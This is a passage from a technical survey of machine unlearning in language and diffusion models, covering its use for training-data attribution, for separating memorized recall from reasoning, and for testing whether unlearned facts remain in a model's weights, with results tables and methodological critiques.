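FUR was not among the seven measures tested, so its diagnosticity is unknown. It finds more faithful chains than the add-mistake test, but that test performed close to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence that the additional chains are really faithful. Yes-or-no versions of the measures did far worse than graded ones (0.01 against 0.82 for the filler test on fact-checking with Qwen), because they often give both explanations the same score and a tie counts as a failure. FUR's hard score is yes-or-no, so its soft score would be the better candidate for a diagnosticity test.

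Testing FUR would also require editing the new fact into the models' weights. Zaman and Srivastava did this only for a side comparison, using MEMIT. In their main experiments, they put the fact in the prompt, where unlearning can't reach it. With a pair of edited models, unlearning "Rihanna is a researcher" should change the "no" from the model that holds this fact, but not the "no" from the other model. If both answers changed equally often, FUR would be measuring damage to the models or uncertainty in their answers.

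## Unlearning training data and checking the result against retraining

The dispute over FUR is hard to settle because nobody knows what a model's answer depended on. For a small model, however, researchers can find out which training data shaped an output by leaving some data out, training again and seeing what changes. Several groups use unlearning as a substitute that takes less compute, and they have checked its results against retraining.

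### Influence as a difference between two trained models

Suppose a developer wants to know which of eight text collections made a model more likely to produce toxic language. Let $D$ be the whole training set, $F$ one of the collections and $Q$ a test set of toxic sentences. Let $L(Q;\theta)$ be the loss on $Q$, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ finds those sentences improbable. The influence of $F$ on $Q$ is

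$$I_{\mathrm{true}}(Q,F) = L(Q;\theta_{D\setminus F}) - L(Q;\theta_{D}),$$

where the subscript gives the data that the model trained on. A positive value means that the toxic sentences are less probable without $F$, so $F$ had made them more probable. This quantity answers the first of the three questions set out earlier, what the model would do if it had never seen the data.

In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) train both models for the same number of steps, so that the comparison reflects the kind of text left out rather than the amount. Otherwise, leaving out a large collection would also mean less training for the second model, and every large collection would look influential.

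### UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv

Retraining takes one full run per collection. Isonuma and Titov replace it with UnTrac, which starts from the finished model $\theta_0$ and runs gradient ascent on batches $z_i$ from $F$:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{i-1}), \qquad I_{\mathrm{UnTrac}}(Q,F) = L(Q;\theta_T) - L(Q;\theta_0).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ the number of steps. UnTrac still needs a separate unlearning run for each collection, about four hours on one GPU in their pretraining experiment. UnTrac-Inv swaps the roles. It unlearns the test set $Q$ once, in $T'$ steps that lead to weights $\theta'_{T'}$, and then measures how much the loss has risen on each training collection:

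$$I_{\mathrm{Inv}}(Q,F) = L(F;\theta'_{T'}) - L(F;\theta_0).$$

The two scores agree when the steps are small. After a single ascent step on the whole of $F$, the change in the loss on $Q$ is approximately

$$L(Q;\theta_1) - L(Q;\theta_0) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(Q;\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla L(F;\theta_0).$$

This is the product of two gradients, and exchanging $Q$ and $F$ leaves it unchanged. It is large if the two gradients point in the same direction. Over many steps, the two runs pass through different weights and their scores diverge, so UnTrac-Inv uses only five steps, each on all 256 test examples.

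The argument assumes plain gradient ascent, but the experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight. On toxic text, UnTrac's correlation with retraining was −0.15 with plain ascent and 0.42 with Adam. Both runs used the same learning rate, at which plain ascent may barely have moved the weights. Still, the derivation is only a rough guide to why UnTrac works with Adam.

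UnTrac-Inv is also "unlearning" only in a loose sense. The model never trained on the test set, so under the strict definition there is nothing to remove. The method uses forgetting only to find out which training data share weights with the test examples.

### Separating the task from the answer format

Gradient ascent on questions with numerical answers could make a model worse at giving any numerical answer. Unlearning would then exaggerate the influence of every dataset with that format. Isonuma and Titov test for this with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, which they fine-tune on four small datasets at once. In experiment A, the test task is to name the number that comes after a given number. Two of the training datasets teach this task, and the other two teach counting the letters in a word. Within each pair, one dataset has answers in digits, like the test, and the other has answers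 in words. Experiment B has the same design with different tasks.

The table gives the influence of each dataset. The scores are standardized within each row, so only the differences along a row mean anything.

| | Same task, same format | Same task, other format | Other task, same format | Other task, other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retraining | 1.26 | 0.69 | −1.06 | −0.89 |
| A: UnTrac | 1.44 | 0.34 | −0.57 | −1.21 |
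| A: UnTrac-Inv | 0.98 | 1.01 | −1.10 | −0.89 |
| B: retraining | 1.15 | 0.84 | −1.03 | −0.96 |
| B: UnTrac | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| B: UnTrac-Inv | 1.06 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −1.25 |

Both methods rank the two datasets with the right task highest, as retraining does. Isonuma and Titov conclude that the format doesn't affect the scores much, which is reasonable for UnTrac-Inv but overstated for UnTrac. In experiment B, the dataset with only the right task scores 1.86 points above the one with only the right format under retraining, but only 0.59 points above it under UnTrac. In experiment A, the gap is 1.76 points under retraining and 0.92 under UnTrac. UnTrac still gets the order right because the task mattered so much more than the format. If the two datasets' effects were closer in size, the same bias could reverse the order.

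### Eight pretraining collections

The larger test uses a 125-million-parameter language model from the OPT family and eight training collections, including Wikipedia, books and news. In one version each collection has 40,000 examples, and in the other the sizes range from 16,000 to 96,000. The test sets contain toxic language (ToxiGen), sentences with gender bias (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). The table shows the correlation between estimated and true influence. The last column gives the best result in each row from five older gradient-based methods that don't use unlearning.

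| Collections | Test set | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Best older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size | ToxiGen | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Equal size | WinoBias | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Equal size | TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Different size | ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Different size | WinoBias | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Different size | TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

All the correlations for unlearning are positive, and no single older method does as consistently well. But most of them are modest, and each is calculated from only eight collections. With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge the problem and average over subsets of each test set, which makes the correlations more stable but adds no collections.

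The ToxiGen test set shows most clearly what unlearning picked up. Retraining showed that two collections, a web crawl and a set of books, had far more influence on toxic text than the rest. These two were identifiable from the unlearning scores but not from the older estimates. However, the researchers also used ToxiGen and the retraining results to choose their learning rate and other settings.

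### Removing a class or a style from an image generator

The reference is better for image generators because each generated image gives its own ranking of the training groups. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ask which group of training images, such as an object class or artistic style, contributed most to a given picture. They use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate pictures starting from pure noise.

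The true influence of group $k$ on a picture $x$ is again a difference between two trained models:

$$\mathrm{LOGOA}_k(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{D}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{D\setminus D_k}).$$

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model assigns to the picture. The log-probability itself takes a lot of computation. Leave-one-group-out (LOGO) retraining produces the second model. GUDA uses the same formula but produces the second model by unlearning.

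Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so GUDA uses a method whose target is the retrained model. A diffusion model normally learns to predict the noise in a noisy image $x_t$, so that subtracting it leads back to the original. For an image in the forget set, GUDA changes the target to noise that leads back to similar images in the retain set $R$:

$$\bar{\varepsilon}_t(x_t) = \sum_{x_r \in R} w_t(x_t,x_r)\,\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_r}{\sigma_t}.$$

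The weights $w_t$ sum to 1 and are largest for retained images close to $x_t$, while $\bar{\alpha}_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The model then turns a noisy horse into something like a deer, much as a model trained without horses would. The full method has the same objective as training on the retain set alone. The practical version uses only the 10 nearest retained images, omits a correction factor and adds a term to preserve the model's predictions on retained images.

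The first experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes with 50,000 training images, and 2,048 generated pictures. The second uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, with 320 pictures and 16 candidate styles. The table gives the share of pictures for which each method and retraining rank the same group first, and the Spearman rank correlation over all groups.

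| | Top group correct | Rank correlation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: GUDA | 0.727 | 0.265 | 2 h 2 min |
| CIFAR-10: best gradient-based method | 0.716 | 0.267 | 35 h 24 min |
| CIFAR-10: image similarity | 0.662 | 0.246 | under 1 min |
| CIFAR-10: LOGO retraining | reference | reference | 207 h 47 min |
| Styles: GUDA | 0.456 | 0.239 | 8 h 54 min |
| Styles: image similarity | 0.338 | 0.117 | under 1 min |
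| Styles: LOGO retraining | reference | reference | 46 h 8 min |

Random guessing would pick the top group in 10% of cases for the classes and about 6% for the styles, so GUDA clearly finds large contributors. On CIFAR-10, it is also about 100 times faster than retraining. It is practically as accurate there as the best gradient-based method, but picking the most similar class is nearly as accurate. For styles, GUDA has a larger advantage over similarity but is only about five times faster than retraining.

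GUDA's rank correlation on CIFAR-10 is only 0.265, and even that contains little information about the nine classes other than the top one. A method that named the top class correctly 73% of the time and ordered the rest at random would already get about 0.19. For the styles, the same calculation gives only about 0.07, so GUDA's ranking of the styles does seem to contain some information about the lesser contributors.

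However, that extra information, about the lower part of the ranking, depends heavily on a seemingly arbitrary choice in the unlearning procedure. To unlearn a style, GUDA trains the model to treat prompts for it as prompts for another style, usually a similar one. When Murata and colleagues picked the replacement style at random, the top-ranked style was still correct in 45% of cases, but the rank correlation dropped from 0.239 to 0.104.

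The retraining reference also has a weakness, because it depends on how the retrained models are scored. Murata and colleagues rescored the same retrained CIFAR-10 models with a direct estimate of log-probability, and the new scores agreed with the original ones on the top class for only 68% of pictures. Under the direct estimate, GUDA's accuracy fell to 0.645 and its rank correlation to 0.187, below the 0.236 and 0.260 of two gradient-based methods. GUDA kept a narrow lead in identifying the top class.

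For the styles, "retraining" means fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 again on 59 of the 60 styles. One style is cubism, and the original model was presumably trained on many cubist paintings before any fine-tuning. The retrained model therefore shows the effect of leaving cubism out of fine-tuning, which may be much smaller than the effect of never training on it at all.

### Unlearning the generated picture

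GUDA needs one unlearned model per group, which is impractical for single images in a training set of 50,000. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, therefore take the UnTrac-Inv route. Their method, MUCS, makes the model forget the generated picture $\hat{x}$ and then looks for training images on which the model has become worse. It minimizes

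$$L(D;\theta) - \lambda\,\min\big(L(\hat{x};\theta),\,L_{\mathrm{null}}\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The first term is ordinary training and the second is gradient ascent with a ceiling. The ceiling $L_{\mathrm{null}}$ is the loss of a network with random weights, and unlearning stops when the picture's loss reaches 95% of it.

Each training image $z_i$ then gets a score for the relative rise in its loss from the original model $\theta_1$ to the unlearned model $\theta_2$:

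$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{L_j(z_i;\theta_2) - L_j(z_i;\theta_1)}{|L_j(z_i;\theta_2)| + |L_j(z_i;\theta_1)| + \epsilon}.$$

The index $j$ runs over 100 noise samples, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both models and all training images get the same 100 samples.

Serrà and colleagues say that forgetting a picture doesn't establish that a training image caused it, so they test causation by retraining. For each of 20 generated pictures, they removed the 2% of training images with the highest scores, trained a new model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same random seed. As a control, they removed images at random. This works because a diffusion model retrained without a random 40% of its data still produces almost the same picture from the same seed. If removing the high-scoring images changes the picture much more than random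 removal does, those images mattered.

They repeated this six times, for 120 pictures per dataset, and measured how well similarity to the original separates the two kinds of removal. A value of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. MUCS scored 0.897 on CIFAR-10, 0.843 on a set of paintings and 0.757 on captioned photographs. The best gradient-based method scored 0.786, 0.762 and 0.715, in the same order. Two earlier methods that also unlearn the generated picture scored between 0.51 and 0.64, so unlearning that picture is not enough to ensure a high score.

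Much of the improvement came from how MUCS measures the loss. Drawing fresh noise for each measurement on the captioned photographs reduced performance by 19%, while changes to the unlearning step reduced it by at most about 4%. A diffusion model's loss varies a lot between noise samples, which can easily hide the small effect of unlearning.

Like GUDA's top-group test, this one checks whether a method finds the largest contributors. It removes the top 2% all at once, so it can't show whether the ranking within that 2% is correct or whether the scores of the other 98% are informative.

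### Small contributors and data that cover for each other

Retraining can itself understate the influence of small contributors. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a curve fitted to a handful of points, where three neighboring points together determine the curve's height at a nearby test point. Removing one of the three and refitting leaves the curve where it was, because the other two are enough, so the removed point had no influence by the retraining standard.

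Yang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in leave-one-out methods, but whether it is one depends on the question. "Nothing" is the correct answer if someone asks what would have changed without that point, but the wrong one if they want to divide credit among the points, for instance to pay artists. Unlearning probes face the same ambiguity when a model has two routes to an answer and needs only one. Removing whole groups reduces the problem because similar items are removed together, but if two groups are similar, either can still make up for the loss of the other.

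Their alternative starts from a baseline that they obtain by unlearning the test example, gradually changes the labels of all the training examples, and adds up each example's effect along the way. They checked it against 5,000 models trained on random subsets of the data to see whether the scores predict which subsets give a low loss. In a simple linear regression, the rank correlation was 0.74 to 0.86. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, it was only 0.16, which was still the best of four methods. Individual training examples are hard to score even when researchers can retrain thousands of models.

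### Settings chosen with the answers at hand

The results also depend on how strongly a method unlearns. In GUDA, a weight controls how strong the forgetting term is relative to the term that protects retained images. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight changed the results as follows.

| Forget-loss weight | Top class correct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.520 | 0.191 |
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 0.251 |
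| 0.03 | 0.727 | 0.265 |

The highest value tried worked best, so an even higher one may work better. Unlearning for 10 passes through the data instead of 20 lowered the accuracy to 0.610, while 50 passes gave 0.717. Too little forgetting therefore hurt accuracy more than too much, at least for a method with a built-in endpoint.

Murata and colleagues could see all this because they had the retrained models. Somebody who needs GUDA because retraining takes too much compute would have to pick a weight without that check, and could easily end up with 0.52. Isonuma and Titov recognize this difficulty and use their ToxiGen settings in all their other experiments, which is a fairer test than tuning each one separately. A reasonable compromise would be to retrain without two or three of the groups, choose the settings on those, and use unlearning for the rest.

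### Models too large to retrain

Even that is infeasible for the pretraining of a large model. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) unlearned 48 datasets from Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and measured the effect on a wide range of abilities. Its method, GRACE, alternates gradient ascent on the target dataset with ordinary training on other text. It stops when the model predicts the target text as poorly as it predicted a shuffled version of that text before unlearning.

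This stopping rule probably goes too far. A model that had never been trained on an article about mathematics would still have learned English, and would predict the article much better than the same words in random order. After GRACE unlearned the mathematical part of Wikipedia, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics and from 5.5 to 7.8 on chemistry, but only from 4.7 to 5.1 on law.

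Zhao and colleagues take this pattern as support for their method, since physics is closer to mathematics than law is. But excessive unlearning would also damage performance on related subjects first. Only retraining without those articles could show how much worse a model would be at physics. The researchers also recommend changes to the mix of training data, such as more books and code. These recommendations are hypotheses until someone tests them by training a model from scratch, which the researchers say they plan to do.

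Success on small models is weak support for such results, partly because large models train in stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two linear models that have seen the same datasets in a different order. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X$, by gradient ascent. If the weights differ by $\Delta\theta_0$ at the start, then after $t$ steps they differ by

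$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0.$$

Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by a factor greater than 1 in the directions that the forget set covers, so their predictions move apart exponentially and can't both stay close to those of one retrained model. Using a separate retrained reference for each order wouldn't help in the long run, because the distance between the two references is fixed.

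Gradient ascent eventually moves a model away from any reference, so experiments with short unlearning runs matter more in practice. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets and varied only where the dataset to be forgotten, a set of refusals, came in the training order. One pass of NPO lowered the log-probability of refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 3.4 if they had come third and by 0.7 if they had come last. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20% with the order.

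Their result applies to methods that use only the forget set, such as UnTrac, but not to GUDA or GRACE. UnTrac's pretraining test couldn't reveal this problem because it used a model trained on all eight collections in one mixture. If a model is trained in several stages, the same unlearning method could rank a dataset higher or lower just because of when the model was trained on it.

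## Removing knowledge to tell recall from reasoning

When a model answers a hard question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or recalled something close to it from training. Some researchers try to separate the two by removing stored material and testing which abilities survive. One group removed the weights that seem to hold memorized text, without targeting any particular text. Another approach is to remove everything about one theorem or algorithm and then ask the model to derive it.

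### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the weights are near a minimum and move a distance $\epsilon$ in direction $v$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, v^{\top}Hv$, where $v^{\top}Hv$ is the curvature in that direction. For a memorized passage, this curvature is very high in some directions, because the model can reproduce the passage word for word only if certain weights barely change.

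A direction used for one memorized passage can have high curvature for that passage but low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose the passage has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction that no other text uses, while a direction used for ordinary grammar has a curvature of 1 for every text. Over a million texts, the average curvature is 0.001 in the passage's direction and 1 in the grammar direction. Directions with low average curvature are therefore those that few texts depend on.

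$H$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it for one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

$$H_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],$$

where $a$ is the activation going into the matrix and $g$ the gradient coming back from its output. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix then splits into simple components,

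$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

and the average curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public training data, the researchers edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

This needs no forget set, so it isn't strictly unlearning, though the researchers chose the layers using passages they knew the model had memorized.

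### What the edit removed

To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses a set of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) drops the components that contribute least to a matrix, regardless of curvature.

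| | Training text recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit carries over to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet does, but the SVD edit carries over about as well. Curvature is therefore one way to find these weights, but it may not be uniquely suited to the task.

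An image classifier gives a cleaner test because the researchers decided what it would have to memorize. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 82%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently, the classifier had learned to recognize most of the mislabelled images, but memorizing the random labels had kept it from giving the true ones.

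With the language model, the effect on other abilities varied a lot. The second column shows how much of the original score remained across the tasks of each kind, and the other columns show the percentage correct on one task.

| Ability | Score kept after curvature edit (%) | Example | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106 | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
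| Open-book facts | 93–99 | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86 | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |

The result for facts is the easiest to interpret. TriviaQA is a trivia quiz with an open-book version that gives the model a relevant Wikipedia page. The model lost 13 points without the page and 4 with it, so most of the damage was to recalling the answer, not to understanding the question or phrasing a reply. Accuracy dropped most on rare facts. It fell by 78% of its original value for which person runs which company, but hardly changed for each country's largest city.

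The logic result is a little weaker than the range suggests, because scores on some reasoning tasks had almost no room to fall. The original model scored 34.8% at tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gives 33%. But it scored 40.4% on logical deductions about five objects, which is well above chance, and that score was the same after the edit.

### Is arithmetic memorized or just fragile?

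Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized, narrowly used directions in the weights more than on general mechanisms. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model up to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic isn't always the first ability an edit damages, which counts against the simpler explanation that any edit breaks it. That explanation draws on the fact that one wrong digit ruins a sum, whereas a model can often still pick the right option in a multiple-choice question after a small disturbance. But BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did and still kept 90% of the GSM8K score, compared with 66%. On a test of multistep arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 27.2% under BalancedSubnet and to 11.6% under the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet did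 more harm to other abilities, such as judging the order of adjectives, where the score fell from 77.2% to 58.8%, compared with 72.8% under the curvature edit.

Without editing the model, the researchers also measured how strongly different inputs activate each group of components. Arithmetic problems, like memorized text, activated the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text did. Activation on logic problems was closer to that on ordinary text. The ranking of tasks by this measure closely matched their ranking by how much the edit reduced performance.

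These controls make it unlikely that fragility is the only cause, but it could still contribute. The edits were similar only in perplexity. The curvature edit changed the model's ten most likely words more, with an overlap with the original model's ten of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for BalancedSubnet, where 1 means no change. A comparison with removing the same number of random components from the same layers is still missing. Task scores for the SVD edit would also help, because that edit matches the curvature edit on both recitation and perplexity.

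Even if arithmetic relies on narrowly used weights, those weights need not hold memorized sums. Low average curvature shows that few texts use a direction, and sums are rare in ordinary text, so a general procedure for addition would also rank low. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that these weights could contain precise and sophisticated structure. One could test for a general procedure by computing the average curvature on text full of sums. Such a procedure should then move up the ranking and survive the edit, while weights that each store a single sum should stay near the bottom.

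*Digital Metabolism* (Peng, Fang and Sun, 2026) reports a smaller experiment and makes a bolder claim on much less evidence. Peng and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to forget 15 facts about which country a city is in. Recall fell from 100% to zero, and a linear probe at layer 20 could no longer identify the facts. The model also began to write out its steps on mathematics problems, which they interpret as reasoning taking the place of recall. They concede that side effects of the training could explain the change. That explanation seems more likely, because the model was trained to forget only 15 facts, all about cities, and the test was on mathematics.

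### Forgetting a result and deriving it again

The curvature edit removes a type of weight, so it can't show whether a model needed some particular memory. Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a test for single results. The experimenter chooses a theorem or algorithm $T$ and unlearns it along with its forget-closure, which consists of

- direct statements of $T$, including proofs and code
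- paraphrases and equivalent formulations
- lemmas and building blocks that entail $T$
- chains of reasoning that lead to $T$ indirectly.

The model then gets permitted axioms and tools and has to derive $T$ again. It succeeds if its formal proof passes a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step. For algorithms, it must pass hidden tests instead. Yang takes success as evidence that the model can construct knowledge, and failure as evidence of a limit. His paper proposes this test but contains no experiment.

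His example for algorithms is Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) string matching, which finds a pattern of $m$ letters in a text of $n$ letters. Suppose a program looks for "ababc", has matched "abab", and then reads a letter other than "c". A naive program moves the pattern along by one place and starts again, which can take about $nm$ steps in total. KMP uses a table prepared in advance, called the prefix function, which records that "abab" both begins and ends with "ab". The program can therefore slide the pattern forward two places and continue without rereading any text, which takes about $n + m$ steps in total.

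Yang would have the model forget KMP, its explanations and its code, and then derive an efficient method from first principles. Difficult test cases and a check on running time would show whether it had succeeded. He gives reasoning about prefix functions as an example of such a derivation. But the prefix function is the central idea of KMP, and his definition of the forget-closure includes such building blocks. If the model keeps it, little is left to discover. If the experimenter removes it, they have to decide whether to also remove the general idea of a string that begins and ends the same way, and then perhaps the idea of preparing a table in advance.

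### Where the forget-closure ends

Research on "deep unlearning" has a formal version of this problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model's knowledge as a set of facts $K$ with a set of inference rules $\mathcal{R}$. If unlearning removes the facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R}),$$

where $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts. To forget that Anna is Ben's aunt, a model must also lose either the fact that Anna is Carl's sister or the fact that Carl is Ben's father. Either will do, so even here there may be several smallest sets to remove.

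The condition can't be met for a theorem while the model keeps the axioms, because a theorem by definition follows from them. Yang needs the model to keep the axioms, so his "indirect routes" can only mean short or familiar ones. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance how long a derivation must be to count as reasoning, which is a large part of what the test was meant to determine.

Removing even the obvious parts of a closure is difficult in practice. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and unlearned only one set. When OLMo-3-7B unlearned computer science claims with gradient difference, its accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the unlearned questions, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. Forgetting carried over well in a Llama model that unlearned medical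 claims with NPO. Its accuracy on the other questions fell from 56% to 15%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 47%. If forgetting barely affects other questions about the same claim, as in OLMo, a model could "rediscover" a claim it still knows. The broader forgetting in the Llama model may leave it too damaged to rediscover anything.

One way around this is to train a model from scratch on text that predates the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes *Talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. That text contains neither KMP nor any programming language, so the model's failure to invent KMP would be weak evidence that it can't reason.

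### A trial with twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since carried out a version of Yang's idea on 20 algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They first fine-tune a model to say it doesn't know an algorithm. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a second model rewards readable answers that reveal nothing about the algorithm. The unlearned model then gets a programming problem that requires a solution as fast as the algorithm, with 128 attempts and up to 20 rounds of feedback in each.

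Without hints, none of the three models recovered KMP, although the original models had solved the KMP problems in 89 to 100% of attempts. All three failed to recover the same nine of the 20 algorithms. The table gives success rates in percent for Gemma-4-12B. For the "Names blocked" column, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only prevented the model from writing algorithm names.

| | Original | Names blocked | Unlearned | Unlearned, with steps explained |
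|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMP | 89 | 53 | 0 | 86 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 52 | 49 | 88 | 100 |
| Stoer–Wagner (minimum cuts) | 93 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 61 | 1 | 0 | 88 |
| Average of all 20 | 80 | 49 | 35 | 73 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the unlearned model's success rate as an approximate upper bound on its ability to invent the algorithm, since any leftover knowledge could only help. This assumes that unlearning did no other harm, but it removed more than the idea behind the algorithm. Even with a hint that explained every step, the unlearned model mostly failed at Stoer–Wagner, while the original model succeeded 93% of the time. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition also fell from 82% to 68%.

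KMP is a better case, because the unlearned model could implement the algorithm once it knew the steps. Even here, the training may have taught the model to avoid the idea. Under the judging instructions in Zhao and colleagues' published Dijkstra example, an answer that correctly states the algorithm's core mechanism earns no reward, even if the model derives it afresh. This discourages the derivation that the later test requires. The effect doesn't always carry over to programming problems, since Gemma did better on Dijkstra after unlearning than before. But about a quarter of its answers to questions about Dijkstra still revealed the algorithm, so its success is weak evidence that it invented the algorithm itself.

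The column with blocked names is probably the most informative, because the model still had all its knowledge but its success rate on Stoer–Wagner and Strassen fell to almost nothing. A model can thus fail to produce an algorithm still stored in its weights just because it can't use the name to retrieve it. These failures therefore can't establish that the models are unable to invent.

### Theorems that nobody had proved before

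Yang's broader question was whether language models can produce new knowledge or only recombine what they have stored. New theorems now answer the first part without any unlearning. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) described an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials of degree $d$ in many yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable must have an influence of at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ on it. This implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most inputs, a classical computer needs at most polynomially more reads of the input than a quantum one.

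*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) recounts how the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system that runs a non-public Anthropic model, and published a complete formalization in Lean. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model can't have recalled the proof from its training data. Small models' failures to reinvent KMP don't show what a system like this can do.

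The Lean check establishes that the proof is correct, but not which stored lemmas and techniques the model used to find it. An unlearning probe could help answer this by removing one known lemma and running the search again. If the lemma had really been removed, a second proof that didn't use it would show that the model could manage without it. If the search failed, the experimenter would need to repeat the search several times with the original model, because a search that succeeded once may fail the next time even with nothing removed.

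## Fine-tuning tests of whether unlearned information is still there

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether a fact has been removed from its weights. A relearning test tries to bring the fact back with a little fine-tuning. But a correct answer afterwards may come from the new training rather than from information still in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a version of the test that separates these two possibilities.

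### Training on some facts and asking about others

Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the answer only if this difference disappears, so that nobody could work out the right year from the unlearned weights. With $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

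$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The definition applies only to facts that a model couldn't guess from its general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps.

1. They collect facts that are independent of one another and split them into five groups of 157.
2. They unlearn all five groups.
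3. They fine-tune the model on four of the groups, called $T$.
4. They test it on the fifth group, called $V$.

Unlearning may have taught the model a general habit of not giving such facts. Fine-tuning on $T$ can break the habit, but it can't supply the facts in $V$. If the model then answers questions about $V$ correctly, those facts must still have been in its weights.

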